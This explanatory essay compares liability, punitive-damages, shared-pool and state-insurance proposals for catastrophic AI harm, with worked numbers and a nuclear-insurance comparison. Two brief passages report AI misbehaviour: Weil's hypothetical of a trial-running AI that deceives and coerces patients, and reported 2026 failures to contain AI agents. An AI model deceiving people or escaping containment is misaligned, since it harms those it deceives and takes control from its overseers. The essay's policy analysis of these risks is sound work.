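Existing insurance for AI agents would pay for a wrecked online shop, but some accidents could cost thousands of times more. For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Friedman argues that people could use AI to attack infrastructure or spread a worse virus. No deployer could pay for the damage, so strict liability gives deployers almost no reason to prevent it.

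### A risk that costs the deployer a dollar

Suppose each agent in the worked example also has a one in ten million chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, however careful its deployer is. That adds $10,000 a year to each agent's expected harm. Including care and ordinary accidents, each agent costs society $15,000 a year, so only 25 of the 100 are worth running. A strictly liable deployer with $10 million can lose no more than that, so the disaster adds only $1 a year per agent to its expected loss. It ignores the risk, and 75 agents still run. Society's gain of $562,500 a year becomes a loss of $187,500.

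Insurance would help only a little. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. Even if a deployer could buy that much cover at cost, it would pay $1,000 a year for a tenth of the risk, and 70 agents would run. Weil also points to harms that would leave nobody to sue or no working court to hear the case, human extinction being the extreme example. Developers have far more money than most deployers, but they can't pay for harms like these either.

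### Charging for near misses

Weil would charge companies for such a disaster before it happens, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for a victim's actual losses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The companies that trained and deployed the system couldn't have been sure that it would misbehave only in this limited way, so a court would make them pay for the injuries and for the larger disaster they had risked.

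*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for each victim's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. CP is this victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total expected harm for which victims could collect damages. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of injury also reduce the risk of uncollectable harm, and EA is the average of that measure across all injuries.

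Suppose the trial system had a one in a million chance of doing $1 trillion of harm, so N, the expected harm, is $1 million. It injures two patients, each with $500,000 in ordinary damages. It deceived the first patient, and precautions that halved such deception would also halve the risk of disaster, so EP is 1. It gave the second patient the wrong dose because of an arithmetic error. Precautions that halved such errors would cut the risk of disaster by only 10 percent, so EP is 0.2. EA, the average of the two, is 0.6. The first patient therefore receives about $833,000 in punitive damages and the second about $167,000, for a total of $1 million.

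Weil suggests that courts estimate CT from the harm a system has actually done. That would make punitive awards far too small when accidents are rare. A careful deployer in the worked example wrecks a shop about once in 3,300 years, so if it paid the $10,000 only then, its expected cost would be $3 a year. Courts would have to use the harm expected beforehand, which is $3,000 a year. The punitive award after a $10 million accident would then be $33.3 million, and the deployer's expected punitive cost would be the full $10,000 a year. If deployers could pay, only the 25 worthwhile agents would run. But a deployer with $10 million already loses everything in the ordinary accident, so the extra award would not change what it does.

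Developers might not be able to pay either. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, a one in a million risk of killing eight billion people would mean $80 billion in punitive damages. Weil would require companies to carry liability insurance, but $80 billion is eight times the limit he mentions.

He also worries that companies would "iron out" the small cases and leave the large risk alone. His formula partly prevents this. If a deployer halves its ordinary accidents without reducing the risk of disaster, CT halves, the punitive award per accident doubles, and the expected punitive bill stays at $10,000. But a deployer that eliminates every ordinary accident pays no punitive damages. It saves $13,000 a year, although society gains only $3,000, and it would save just as much by hiding the accidents from victims.

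The approach also depends on smaller accidents that resemble the large one. Weil (2024) accepts in *The limits of liability* that it would not work for dangers unlikely to give any warning. The research institute LawAI (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the summer of 2026. These near misses don't show that the worst dangers would give similar warnings.

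American courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil doubts that they will drop this requirement without legislation. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that awards for harm that never happened might be unconstitutional, that courts would estimate the risks haphazardly, and that companies might find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average. He also argues that regulators would have a harder job because they would have to know both how large a risk is and what to do about it.

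### How the United States insures nuclear power

American law on nuclear accidents settles in advance who will pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes a reactor's owner responsible for all damages that courts award to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so its liability is close to strict. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the sources of money for an accident at one reactor:

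| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 percent more | About $750 million |
| Above the cap of about $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress provides money | Not fixed |

Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average first-layer premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025. The largest payout so far was about $71 million, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody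 knows how well it would work.

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because it lowers the industry's insurance costs and protects it from the worst losses. Supporters say the scheme gives victims a secure source of money, perhaps faster than ordinary lawsuits would, at little cost to taxpayers. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

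If a reactor owner has $5 billion, victims of an accident could collect up to $16.3 billion under the scheme, compared with at most $5 billion from the owner alone. But the owner would pay only about $166 million for each of its reactors, the same as owners who had nothing to do with the accident. It would also lose an expensive reactor, which gives it a strong reason to be careful, but its liability to strangers adds little to that.

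In the nuclear scheme, the operator corresponds to the deployer of an AI agent and is liable instead of the company that designed the reactor. This is practical because reactor owners are few, large and licensed. AI deployers are numerous, and most are neither large nor licensed, so the other three proposals put the cost on developers.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes a shared layer of liability for frontier AI companies, the developers of the most advanced models. If one of them caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others would have to pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on its risk, calculated with a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. American banks pay for deposit insurance in a similar way.

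Suppose a developer with $100 billion causes $400 billion of damage. The other companies owe the remaining $300 billion, and one that accounts for 20 percent of their combined riskiness pays $60 billion. If that company had halved its riskiness beforehand, it would pay about $33 billion.

Friedman expects companies in this position to watch one another and share safety tools, since a rival's accident could cost them billions. They might also agree on common safety practices, which the law could exempt from competition rules, or set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done.

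The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a company might take more risks if its rivals will pay. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay nothing until the responsible company had used up its own money. That company would lose as much as it would without the scheme, and much more than a reactor owner loses under the nuclear scheme. Friedman would consider rescuing a company earlier if, for example, it was close to a major safety breakthrough. The rescue might then be a loan, but it would still weaken the company's reason to be careful.

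The formula is a bigger weakness because computing power and revenue mostly measure a company's size, so a developer that tested its models thoroughly might owe as much as a careless one. The pool is also limited. Five companies with $500 billion each could pay a total of $2.5 trillion, less than a sixth of what the pandemic cost the United States, and a catastrophe caused by AI would probably reduce the value of all five.

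### The state as insurer

Trout proposes that the state cover the disasters that private insurers can't, and charge developers in advance. Any developer that trained a model above a certain computing threshold would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. If a run had a one in 10,000 chance of leading to a $1 trillion disaster, the fee would be $100 million. Safety work that halved the risk would save the developer $50 million, even if the developer could never have paid for the disaster.

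The state would have to know the risk to set the right fee. Trout criticises earlier government fees for nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power and so gave its owner no reason to run it more safely. For AI, Trout proposes regular surveys of experts, including some who work for the developers. Respondents would earn more when their answer was more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as most others are honest too. Developers would still have a reason to understate their risks, so the state could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and make sure that most respondents were independent.

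Weil prefers liability to a tax of this kind because two systems of the same size can differ greatly in danger, which nobody can yet measure before release. If the government could measure it, he argues, it could simply decide which systems to allow. Trout's survey would collect what experts know, but they could all answer honestly and still be wrong. Trout's sample question covers only a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so careful developers would pay the same as careless ones unless the survey covered developers individually.

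A fee for each training run does little to limit the number of agents. Once a developer has paid it, additional deployments are free, even if they add to the danger. A fee that rose with use would discourage additional deployments, but the state would have to monitor how much customers used each model.

Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster either. For those risks the scheme would be a tax, not insurance. Trout would spend some of the money on safety research, with larger top-ups for projects that many developers supported.

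### A bill for frontier developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, offered American states a model liability law. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The deaths, injuries and damage could come from one event or build up over 12 months. The bill covers developers that have trained a model using more than about 10²⁶ calculations.

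If several such developers contributed to a model, victims could claim the full amount from any of them. A developer that let people download its model would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Contracts that made customers cover a developer's liability would be void.

The bill could fill a gap in insurance for deployers. If a fault in one model made 1,000 agents wreck 1,000 shops, causing $10 billion of damage, the total would pass the bill's threshold, provided courts counted wrecked computer systems as property. The developer would then have to pay, even if the deployers' insurance excluded damage caused by faults in the model.

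Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives a company that can't pay better incentives than strict liability does, and that argument applies fully here. A strictly liable developer with less than $1 trillion would lose everything whether its model did $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion, so liability gives it no reason to choose the less destructive way of releasing the model. The bill doesn't require insurance or create a fund to cover what a developer can't pay.

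The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability on the grounds that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence. That is a good argument for applying strict liability to a $5 billion accident, which a large developer could pay for, but it doesn't answer Ramakrishnan's point about a $5 trillion one. Friedman's shared layer could supply some of the missing money, since it would work with any rule about who is liable.

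An Illinois bill would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over disasters of this size if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported it, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

Of the four proposals, only Weil's would charge deployers for the risk of disaster. He would hold each company in the chain strictly liable if its own part was abnormally dangerous, and liable only for negligence otherwise. Friedman's pool includes only frontier companies, and Trout wants only developers to be liable for these risks. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts independent deployers from its rule but leaves other law in place, so a state could adopt it alongside strict deployer liability for ordinary accidents.

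Exempting deployers makes sense where they could neither prevent the disaster nor pay for it, but it makes less sense for a company that gives an agent control of a power grid, because the developer may not know about that decision.

### Rules before release

Ramakrishnan concludes that no form of liability is enough for the most advanced AI. Society depends on developers to find out what their models might do, but lawsuits give them a reason not to investigate. Even negligence law gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it, because a court might mistakenly hold it liable even if it took care.

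Liability can also make a company more reckless after it has done serious harm. Suppose a developer with $20 billion expects to owe $60 billion in damages. Its owners will get nothing unless it earns a great deal before the case ends. It could rush out a new model with a 10 percent chance of earning $100 billion and a 10 percent chance of doing another $500 billion of harm. On average this costs society $40 billion, but the owners gain an expected $6 billion. Ramakrishnan calls this a gamble for resurrection.

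He considers several ways to strengthen liability, including making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent investigators, but he doubts that these would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give officials or independent experts the power to check that they do so before anyone is harmed. Nuclear operators already face both kinds of control, since they need a licence to run a reactor and are liable if it harms the public.

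Weil trusts regulators less, because he doubts that Congress knows better than the leading developers how to make AI safe. He likes liability because it leaves that question to the companies. But he would accept rules that don't replace the right to sue, and he recognises that liability has little influence on governments that run AI themselves or on foreign developers with no assets in the victim's country. Regulators would also need to know less under Ramakrishnan's proposal than Weil fears, because they could require a developer to investigate a danger without telling it how to build the model.

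Weil himself suggests a rule under which a regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do, and the developer could release the system only after buying that much insurance. For a system that could do $1 trillion of harm, no insurer would sell enough cover, so the requirement would amount to a ban.
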